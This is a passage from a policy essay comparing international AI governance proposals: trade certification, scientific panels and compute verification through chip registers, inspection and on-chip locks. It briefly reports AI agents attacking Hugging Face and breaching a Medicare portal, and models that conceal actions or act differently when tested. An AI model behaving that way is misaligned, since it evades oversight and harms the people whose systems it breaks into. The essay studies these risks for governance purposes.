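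In the stronger version of the plan, a state must adopt these trade bans to be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally means giving up some trade, so each state would prefer to leave it to the others. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. The paper acknowledges that the arrangement could also collapse. If one of the largest markets left, every other member would have to choose between trading with it and staying certified, and several might leave too.

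Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that their plan could begin with just a few major players. It excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes because, they argue, arms control is slow and most frontier systems come from private companies. A government could presumably avoid the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry.

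The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer looking at a car or a piece of software cannot tell which models helped to design it, whereas an airliner has a registration number and has to land somewhere. Trager and colleagues say trade controls would have to change to deal with software. Until they do, the ban would work best against services that a foreign developer sells openly under its own name.

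### Altman's offer of access

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed something similar in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026, with more emphasis on the reward. He wants an American-led forum of governments, independent experts and others to set standards and assess the capabilities and risks of AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would also make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". His models include aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

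Altman had already called for an American-led coalition in 2024, then to keep the lead over authoritarian states, partly through export controls (Fortune, 2024). The 2026 version is more inclusive, and Altman argues that no single country should dominate AI. He also says the forum could govern the laboratories themselves and protect them from commercial pressure to race.

Many governments want access, and a country without a frontier developer would give up little by accepting the rules. But the value of the promise depends on the supplier's willingness to keep it. A country that followed every rule of a forum would still not have been protected from the American order that suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026, unless the United States had agreed to limit its power to issue such orders. OpenAI would benefit commercially from an arrangement that rewards compliance with access to American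 models.

SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of how companies train frontier models. Withholding access could discipline a customer, but it would do much less to OpenAI, which already has the technology, unless the American government or OpenAI's foreign customers were willing to act on the forum's findings.

### States that can manage without the market

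Exclusion is a weak threat against a state, such as China, that makes its own chips and trains its own models. The evidence from FATF does not settle how such a state would respond, because inflows fell mainly in developing countries and in economies more open to trade and foreign capital. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample, partly because of its size.

Aviation suggests that restricting market access has little effect on a country that has already lost it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries closed their airspace to Russian airlines and cut off aircraft parts. Russia moved hundreds of leased foreign aircraft onto its own register and kept flying them at home. When the FAA lowered Russia's safety rating that April, the decision had little practical effect, because Russian airlines could not fly to the United States anyway.

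The IAIO could also threaten to take away little from China in advanced AI chips, because the United States already restricts their sale there. It might offer to restore the supply, which would be a real incentive. But China could accept the standards, pass the audit and still not get the chips. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying them but not sufficient, since governments restrict these exports for other reasons too.

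The import ban has more potential, because China exports an enormous quantity of goods and more and more of them will involve AI. A ban on all goods that involve AI would hurt China badly, but it would also hurt the countries that import them, so they would be unlikely to go through with it. A ban on Chinese AI services alone would hurt importing countries less, but China could also tolerate it more easily.

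Excluding the United States would be even harder, since other countries depend on its models and chips, and its government opposes a global regulator. American companies are more exposed to exclusion than their government is. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Google and Microsoft adopted European privacy rules to keep their European customers, although the United States had not joined any agreement. A group of large importers could likewise require foreign developers of frontier AI to meet a common standard. The standard would cover models sold in those countries, but not necessarily models that a developer uses only internally, such as the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

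### Certifying before the tests are ready

ICAO can require aircraft to carry a collision-warning device, and engineers can test whether it works. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a frontier model is safe. In 2023 Trager and colleagues described model evaluation as an emerging field and proposed starting certification only once states had agreed on minimum standards. Ho and colleagues doubted that an international body could write standards fast enough to keep up with the technology. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* still describes some of the company's work as "pre-standardization".

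An early certificate could cover the regulator's abilities instead of the model's safety. Auditors could check whether the regulator knows about every large training run in the country, whether it can stop one, whether developers protect their model weights and how quickly they report incidents. They could do this without settling how to measure a model's ability to hack or design a weapon. Governments would have to make clear that the certificate did not mean any model was safe, since companies would be tempted to advertise it that way.

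If access to trade depends on meeting weak standards, governments will do what auditors measure, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that FATF's lists can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance with real economic costs. FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, more than thirty years after FATF was founded, puts more weight on whether countries' laws work in practice. An AI certifier would need to make that shift sooner.

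Because FATF is informal, it can revise its rules without amending a treaty. An AI body would need the same freedom, but frequent revisions would leave companies unsure whether the model they build on today will still be legal to export next year. It might be sensible to publish audits for a few years before any trade depends on them.

### Who writes the rules

When the penalty is losing access to a market, the states with the largest markets have the most power and are likely to write the rules to suit themselves. In the clearest example, FATF's forty or so members set standards for about 200 economies, and the financial cost of being listed falls mainly on poorer countries. Julia Morse, a political scientist writing in Microsoft's collection, warns that such networks of officials can become clubs that exclude developing countries. The United States would be in charge of Altman's forum from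 the start.

FATF has put its own members on the grey list, Iceland in 2019 and Turkey in 2021, though neither is a great power. Its 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible mark because it let companies conceal their owners, but listing depends on a country's overall results, and the United States stayed off the list.

Defenders of these arrangements can point out that large markets impose their own rules even without an international body. ICAO was slow to act on aircraft emissions, so the European Union drew up its own scheme, which would also charge foreign airlines. ICAO's members then negotiated a compromise, with a voluntary phase that China and Russia declined to join and a compulsory one from 2027. Europe's market power forced the negotiation, but other countries had some say in the result, which they would not have had if Europe had gone ahead alone.

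Trager and colleagues would give the IAIO a board with seats for states with and without frontier AI, technical experts, and civil society. They accept that the leading states may need extra influence, through weighted votes or permanent seats, because otherwise they might not join. This is probably realistic, but in accepting it they concede much of the objection. ICAO answers the objection better, because every member can vote against a standard or declare a difference from it. States with the largest markets can still punish a member that does so, but they cannot claim that it agreed to the rule.

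## Scientific assessment without power to compel

A government that will not admit inspectors or let other states certify its laws may still accept a body that only publishes reports. The best-known body of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations organisations set up in 1988. It now has 195 member governments.

### How governments approve a climate report

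The IPCC's volunteer authors assess what other scientists have published. The IPCC does no research and does not monitor the climate. Governments first agree on the outline of a report and nominate experts, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses the authors. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

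The full report is too long for most officials, who read its summary for policymakers instead. Government delegates go through this summary line by line, while the authors check that each change agrees with the chapters. The delegates decide by consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence, and in 2021 they needed two weeks. After approving the summary, delegates accept the full report without debating its wording.

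The IPCC is not allowed to recommend policies, but it can calculate how far emissions would have to fall to give the world a 50% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C.

Line-by-line approval makes the findings harder to dismiss, since a government can't easily call a sentence alarmist after approving it. It also lets governments remove what they dislike. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, delegates cut figures from a summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates would approve his part of the summary only after deleting almost 75 per cent of the text. The chapters still contained what was cut, but far fewer people read them.

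A full cycle of IPCC reports usually takes five to seven years, but the last one ran from 2015 to 2023. In 2024 and 2025 governments repeatedly failed to agree even on a timetable for the next reports. The IPCC can work faster on a narrow question, but its special report on 1.5°C of warming still took almost three years, from governments' request in December 2015 to their approval in October 2018.

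### From an ozone assessment to a binding limit

The expert panels on the ozone layer also cannot compel anyone, but they advise a meeting of governments that can. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. At least every four years, its members must review the limits in light of the panels' reports. One panel assesses the science of the atmosphere, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the cost and availability of substitutes.

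The treaty's members can tighten the limit on a chemical already on its list through a procedure called an adjustment. They try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds majority vote is enough, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new limit binds every member six months after the United Nations sends out formal notice, without fresh ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment to the treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it.

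The members used an adjustment to phase out CFCs sooner. In October 1991 the science panel announced that ozone was thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun, and not just in winter. The technical panel concluded that industrial countries could give up nearly all CFCs by the middle of the decade. In November 1992 the members met in Copenhagen and moved the deadline for those countries from 2000 to 1996. The adjustment took effect on 22 September 1993, less than two years after the science panel's announcement.

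The original treaty would have allowed an industrial country that used 100,000 tonnes of the main CFCs in 1986, the baseline year, to use 80,000 tonnes in 1996. A first adjustment in 1990 lowered that limit to 50,000 tonnes, and the changes agreed in Copenhagen lowered it to zero, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

The members appear to have made all their adjustments by consensus, so being able to outvote a reluctant state has mattered less than not having to ratify each adjustment. It also helped that chemical companies were already developing substitutes, that developing countries had ten extra years and financial help, and that a limit in tonnes is easy to state. An AI treaty could let its members lower a compute threshold in the same way, but states would first have to ratify the treaty itself.

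### The United Nations panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was not created by a treaty of this kind. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the United Nations. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. They are to synthesise and analyse existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Their remit excludes military AI.

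The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. It appointed the members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. They come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first assessment on 1 July, calling it preliminary. The members wrote it in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Its topics range from medical translation into African languages to the loss of control over AI agents. On frontier AI, the members report that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent, and that most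 countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. According to the panel, there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and evidence is accumulating that some already do not.

The panel's members had full discretion over this text, and governments did not approve it. The members describe it as a broad consensus, which no member has to endorse in every detail. The panel can therefore publish much faster than the IPCC, but a government that dislikes a finding has never agreed to that finding.

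After publication, the panel's findings go through several more rounds of discussion. Its members presented their report in July at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days and whose co-chairs write a summary. The next annual report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That meeting's co-chairs will then consult governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel. The review may also decide whether the panel continues. Nothing in the UN procedure obliges a state or a company to do anything, whereas under the Montreal Protocol a scientific finding led to a binding limit in about the same time.

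### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which began at a government summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory group. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. Governments can comment, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in. *Time* reported that the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to back the second.

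The Safety Report has a narrower subject than the UN assessment. It focuses on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks that arise from it and the methods for managing them, and leaves out most of the UN panel's material on farming, schools and languages. The first edition came out in January 2025, and its writers issued two shorter updates that autumn because they thought a year was too long to wait for the next edition.

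The overlap between the UN panel and the Safety Report might help them avoid contradicting each other over small points. But it also means that when they agree, governments have less independent confirmation than they might think. For example, the UN panel's central worry is the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. This was a theme of the Safety Report in 2025, under the same name.

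### What the scientists can see

None of these scientific bodies can require a company to hand over anything.

| | Final decision on the text | Right to information | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments for the summary, authors for the chapters | None | Published research |
| Ozone panels | The panels | None of their own, but members of the treaty must report production and trade every year | Research, members' reports and industry experts |
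| UN panel on AI | Its 40 members | None | Published research and what developers disclose |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair and writers | None | The same, with comments from governments and companies |

Climate and ozone scientists can manage without a right to compel access because anyone can sample the atmosphere. In 2018 researchers measuring the air found that one CFC was declining more slowly than expected, and others later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Neither finding required access to a factory. Frontier AI has no equivalent of air samples. Outsiders can test the public version of a model, but they can't see training records, internal test results or models that a company uses only internally.

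The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. It also notes that government experts, despite some compulsory disclosure, mostly get the test data that developers choose to share. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. One possible check is to train a second program to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but examiners need the developer's permission to do this with a closed model.

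The Safety Report's secretariat is based in the British institute that tests unreleased models, but the institute's agreements with developers do not extend that access to the report. An adviser may still learn things that an inspector would not, because a company might speak more freely to scientists who cannot penalize it. However, the company can also stop talking when the questions become uncomfortable.

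### The case for starting with advice

States risk little by accepting an advisory body, because they keep their laws and laboratories and can ignore its findings. This probably explains why the United Nations could create the panel without a vote, even though no state with a frontier industry has offered to put its laboratories under international control. Even so, some see a loss of sovereignty. The Inquirer reports that when the General Assembly appointed the members, the American delegate objected that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The resolution gives the panel no such authority, so she may have been worried about what would follow.

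Supporters also argue that states need to agree on facts before they can agree on rules. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the members that they would help governments move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to workable solutions. Two governments that disagree about whether a model can help an amateur make a virus are unlikely to agree on a limit for such models. A common assessment is most useful to countries that cannot test models themselves. The UN panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

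The history of climate policy offers only modest support for the argument that a scientific panel can prompt governments to act together. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped to produce a climate treaty two years later, and later reports informed the Paris Agreement. But annual greenhouse gas emissions were 54 per cent higher in 2019 than in 1990. Governments increasingly agreed on the science but still disagreed about who should pay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* cites climate and biodiversity as evidence that a panel can bring about collective action if it balances political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The IPCC has had a good deal of both, which suggests that they are not enough to make governments cut emissions.

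The ozone case departs from the proposed order because governments agreed on the first rules before they had shared facts. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. The protocol set a modest limit and included a procedure for changing it. Agreement on the facts later led governments to tighten the rules.

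### Consensus and neutrality

Consensus can weaken a report even when governments take no part in it. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said the UN panel had deliberately been cautious and included only findings with broad scientific agreement. A risk that ten of the forty members consider serious might therefore be left out or described in milder terms. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened, because the members have not published their drafts. The members still warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and they list questions on which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI helps terrorists make biological weapons.

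A ban on recommendations also does not keep politics out. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already a political choice. He points out that the panel warns about the power of a few companies while encouraging poorer countries to build up AI capacity, even though they would mostly need those companies' money and equipment to do so. The panel has not overlooked this problem, since it discusses dependence on foreign suppliers and the advantages of models that anyone can download. It also calls a United Nations platform for dialogue "one promising option", which is hard to distinguish from a mild recommendation.

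Accascina raises a different objection, that time spent on advice makes a multilateral system politically harder to establish. The companies and their home governments are already making their own arrangements for testing and access. Once these are in place, he argues, it will be easier to extend them than to replace them. This is plausible, although a country that joined the British or American arrangements might get more information from them than from a new UN office.

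### How much changes between reports

The preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete, as measured by how long they take people, doubled every four to seven months. If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). Over a five-year cycle, with a doubling every four months, that is

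2^(60/4) = 2^15 = 32,768.

The length of task that AI can do would double fifteen times between one report and the next. If AI could do an hour's work when a report was begun, it would be able to do about 16 years of full-time work when the report was finished. No one knows whether the trend will last five years, and it covers only some kinds of software work, so this is not a forecast. METR, which measures the trend, warned in May 2026 that its results were unreliable for tasks of more than 16 hours. But anyone planning a report would reach a similar answer using the slower rate.

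| Interval | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | About 380 times |

At the current rate, the world warms by a little over 0.1°C in five years, so a five-year-old IPCC report is still useful. An AI report that old would mostly describe systems nobody uses any more. Annual reports are much better, but within a year the length of tasks AI systems can complete could still grow eightfold, from a morning to most of a working week.

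The UN panel addresses this with thematic briefs. On 21 September 2026 it published its first, on an attack by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief appeared ten weeks after the attack, which OpenAI dates to 11–13 July, and less than four weeks after OpenAI and two outside organisations published their investigations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, attributes the incident partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. The panel's members are more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as reassurance. They released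 an unedited version of the brief, and the United Nations had no power to review their findings.

The second brief, on 22 November, covered a different subject. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel advised countries to consider narrower systems or adapted open models instead of building their own frontier models. This advice may be more useful to most UN members than another study of OpenAI, but it also shows that the panel's forty volunteers must divide their time among many subjects. The panel issued two briefs in its first nine months, so governments cannot count on one for every important development.

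A brief can also be no more complete than the public record. When the first brief came out, OpenAI and the Australian government both knew about the Medicare breach, but the public did not. Nobody had a duty to tell the panel, which presumably assessed the control of OpenAI's agents without knowing about the breach.

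## Counting and checking compute

The scientists on the UN panel usually learn about a training run when its developer announces it. An authority could count AI chips instead of depending on the developer, as most proposals suggest.

These chips are expensive physical objects. An H100 cost about 34,000 dollars on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. At that price, 3.4 billion dollars would buy 100,000 of them, roughly the number at the largest site in September 2024. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists.

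Few companies can make leading AI chips. In November 2026 TSMC still fabricated nearly all of them, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supplied most of the fast memory they use. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three.

The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Huawei made about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that its 2026 output will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. This leaves only a small gap in the count for now, but closing it would require China's cooperation.

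Developers run the chips in a few very large sites. These are the four largest by power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (used by Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (used by OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
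| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, nearly three times the roughly 800 MW that San Diego uses on average. China has no publicly known site on this scale. In *AI chips*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. It also estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

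### How much computation a training run takes

The number of chips limits how large a model someone can train in a given time. The size of a training run follows approximately from the size of the model and the amount of data:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct the error. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those parameters count.

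The amount of computation that a group of chips can do is

computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend some of the time waiting for data or for each other. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. At 40% utilisation it does about 4 × 10^14. For 100,000 chips and a run of 10^26 FLOP, the time is

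10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| H100 chips | Size of the run | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | About 29 days |
| 16 | 10^22 FLOP | About 18 days |
| 16 | 10^24 FLOP | About five years |

Sixteen chips fit in two servers and would have cost about half a million dollars in 2022. An authority that oversaw only runs of 10^26 FLOP could ignore them, because they would need almost 500 years to complete one. If it oversaw runs of 10^22 FLOP, it would have to know about every such pair of servers.

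Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must assess the risks and report serious incidents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the European Commission also treats 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. The American executive order of 2023 also covered hardware. Until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, cloud companies had to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s.

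A fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a growth rate of 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the largest runs become about 17 times bigger in two years, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers many ordinary ones. Better algorithms also make smaller runs more capable, so capable models can fall below the threshold.

Developers can also get around a threshold without breaking it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how a company could train a large model above the threshold, keep it private and use it to teach a smaller model for sale. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it, and letting a model compute for longer before it answers can make it more capable with no further training. Counting compute also requires a rule about numerical precision, because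 halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report, with no independent technical way to check them.

### Following chips from the factory

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms for checking or controlling chips as of April 2026. Its four grades are "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering but no basic research), "requires R&D" (plausible but has no working prototype) and "speculative". Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a check would still work if a dangerous model needed less compute, which would let a violator use a smaller site. The table combines the two, with the readiness grades in the middle column.

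| Check | Readiness | If violations need less compute |
|---|---|---|
| Registration at manufacture | Near-term | Still works, unless small secret chip factories become possible |
| Tracking of transfers | Deployable for trade data and export controls; near-term for locating chips by software; R&D for tamper-resistant location hardware | Still works, but stealing enough chips in transit gets easier |
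| Site inspection | Deployable | Still works at known sites, at higher cost |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for finding large loads; near-term for telling AI from other uses | Much less reliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Checks on what chips are doing | Deployable for cloud records and for sorting jobs at cooperative sites; R&D for proof of training | Still works at known sites, at higher cost |
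| Functions built into the chip | R&D for metering and off-switches; speculative for joint approval by several parties | Still works on chips that have them |

A register would give each chip an identity at the factory and record its owners until the chip was destroyed, much as nuclear accounting tracks uranium. It would show how many chips exist and who is supposed to have them. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, so new chips would be registered at only a few sites. Existing chips would be harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently counted as H100-equivalents) to the companies that owned them. The owners of the rest would have to declare their chips, or inspectors would have to find them.

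Growth would gradually reduce the problem of chips made before the register began. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continued, the total computing power of all chips would double at about the same rate, and after three years the older chips would provide only about a sixteenth of it. But they would still work, and a treaty that limited new production would keep their share high for longer.

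Once a chip leaves the factory, customs records can show whether it went where the seller said. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, so investigators can use a gap like this to decide where to look, but it does not prove smuggling.

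A more direct way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a trusted server, which sends it a coded message that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be congested. One estimate is that setting up and running such a system, with several dozen servers around the world, would cost under a million dollars over several years. A chip that stops replying may be broken, offline or stolen, and someone would have to go and check. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer can rent it from another continent.

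### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the register, look for signs of tampering and ask the staff what they are running, all without new technology. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, many of which do not run AI. An international inspectorate could plausibly visit them all. The same estimate gives between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, enough power for only about 100 H100s. Visiting all of these regularly would take a much larger staff.

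Inspectors could test a random sample of chips at a large site instead of checking every one. If a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly replaced 1,000 of them with dummies, testing 300 at random gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. If the company has replaced only 16, they would have to test about 17,000 for the same chance. Low thresholds therefore make inspection more expensive, even when inspectors know where to go. Koopmanschap and Barten would avoid sampling by keeping every chip under continuous watch, with cameras, resident inspectors and the option of cutting the power. That would probably work technically, but they did not assess whether any state would accept it.

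### Finding undeclared sites by their power use

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large site needs conspicuous equipment to remove it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and usually has an array of tall cooling towers next to a fairly small building, an unusual layout that is noticeable from a satellite. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

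By the formula above, a site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites find reliably, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A site with 1,000, too small for satellites to find reliably, would reach it in under ten months. A developer who deliberately hides a site may also be able to build a larger one undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

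Electricity companies' records can also help identify data centres, if the companies or their government cooperate. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published figures on how often power monitoring would misidentify another activity as AI training.

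Power is also a rough guide to computing capacity. New Carlisle draws more power than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips. The power figures are themselves approximate when outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the real figure for New Carlisle could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW.

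### Checking what the chips are doing

A legal data centre may be training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Cloud companies can already tell a good deal about this from their billing records, which show who rented how many chips and for how long. They can also use software to identify types of job from power draw, network traffic and similar signs. In one test, such a program recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, though apparently nobody tried to deceive it. The software works less well when a customer splits training among several cloud companies, and no single company's records then show the whole run. Billing records also don't cover developers that train on their own chips.

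Researchers have proposed a stricter check known as proof of training. During a run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, records which data it used next and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so that it cannot alter the record later. The inspectors then pick a stretch of the run and repeat it from the saved weights with the same data. If the result matches the next saved copy, the developer probably trained the model as it said. Because this exposes valuable weights and data, one proposal is to repeat the training on a group of computers that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades proof of training as R&D because no version is yet both efficient and provably secure.

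Repeating a declared run shows that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would have to check that by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and about 0.91 × 10^26 at 35%. The difference is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole model. Unless inspectors could measure utilisation to within a few percentage points, a substantial run could go undetected. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at a large reprocessing plant, where the normal accounting error exceeds a significant quantity of plutonium.

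### Functions built into the chip

A counter inside each chip could supply the missing measurement. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. They might be good enough for a national regulator dealing with cooperative companies. For a treaty between rivals, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a separate processor in a sealed case, which would monitor everything going into and out of the AI chip and erase its secret keys if someone opened the case. Nobody has yet worked out how much this would slow the chip down.

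Another design spreads thousands of tiny locks across the chip. Each lock lets the chip do a set amount of work, then requires a new digitally signed licence. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. An authority could switch off chips it had never found by no longer issuing licences, which makes this the closest option to withholding an input after selling it. A large run could require signatures from several governments, but that idea is still graded speculative and has no prototype.

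A chip's owner has physical access to it and plenty of time to attack it. Companies that only want to avoid paperwork would probably try to exploit weak software, which good design can largely prevent. A state with a specialised laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be far too slow. It might do better to tamper with the design or the factory, since that would affect every chip in a production run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore argues for chips on which tampering leaves evidence, rather than expecting chips to be unbreakable. Inspectors would still have to visit to check for that evidence.

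Time is a more immediate problem. The review cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the leading chip companies had started in April 2026, these functions would have become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Older chips would never have them. Governments would also have to agree on who controls the licences. If only the country that designs the chips controlled them, it could switch off any buyer's data centres.

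### How many chips an inventory would miss

Chip smuggling into China is the best available test of how well governments can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has strong motives to enforce the rules. In September, C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through routes including university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

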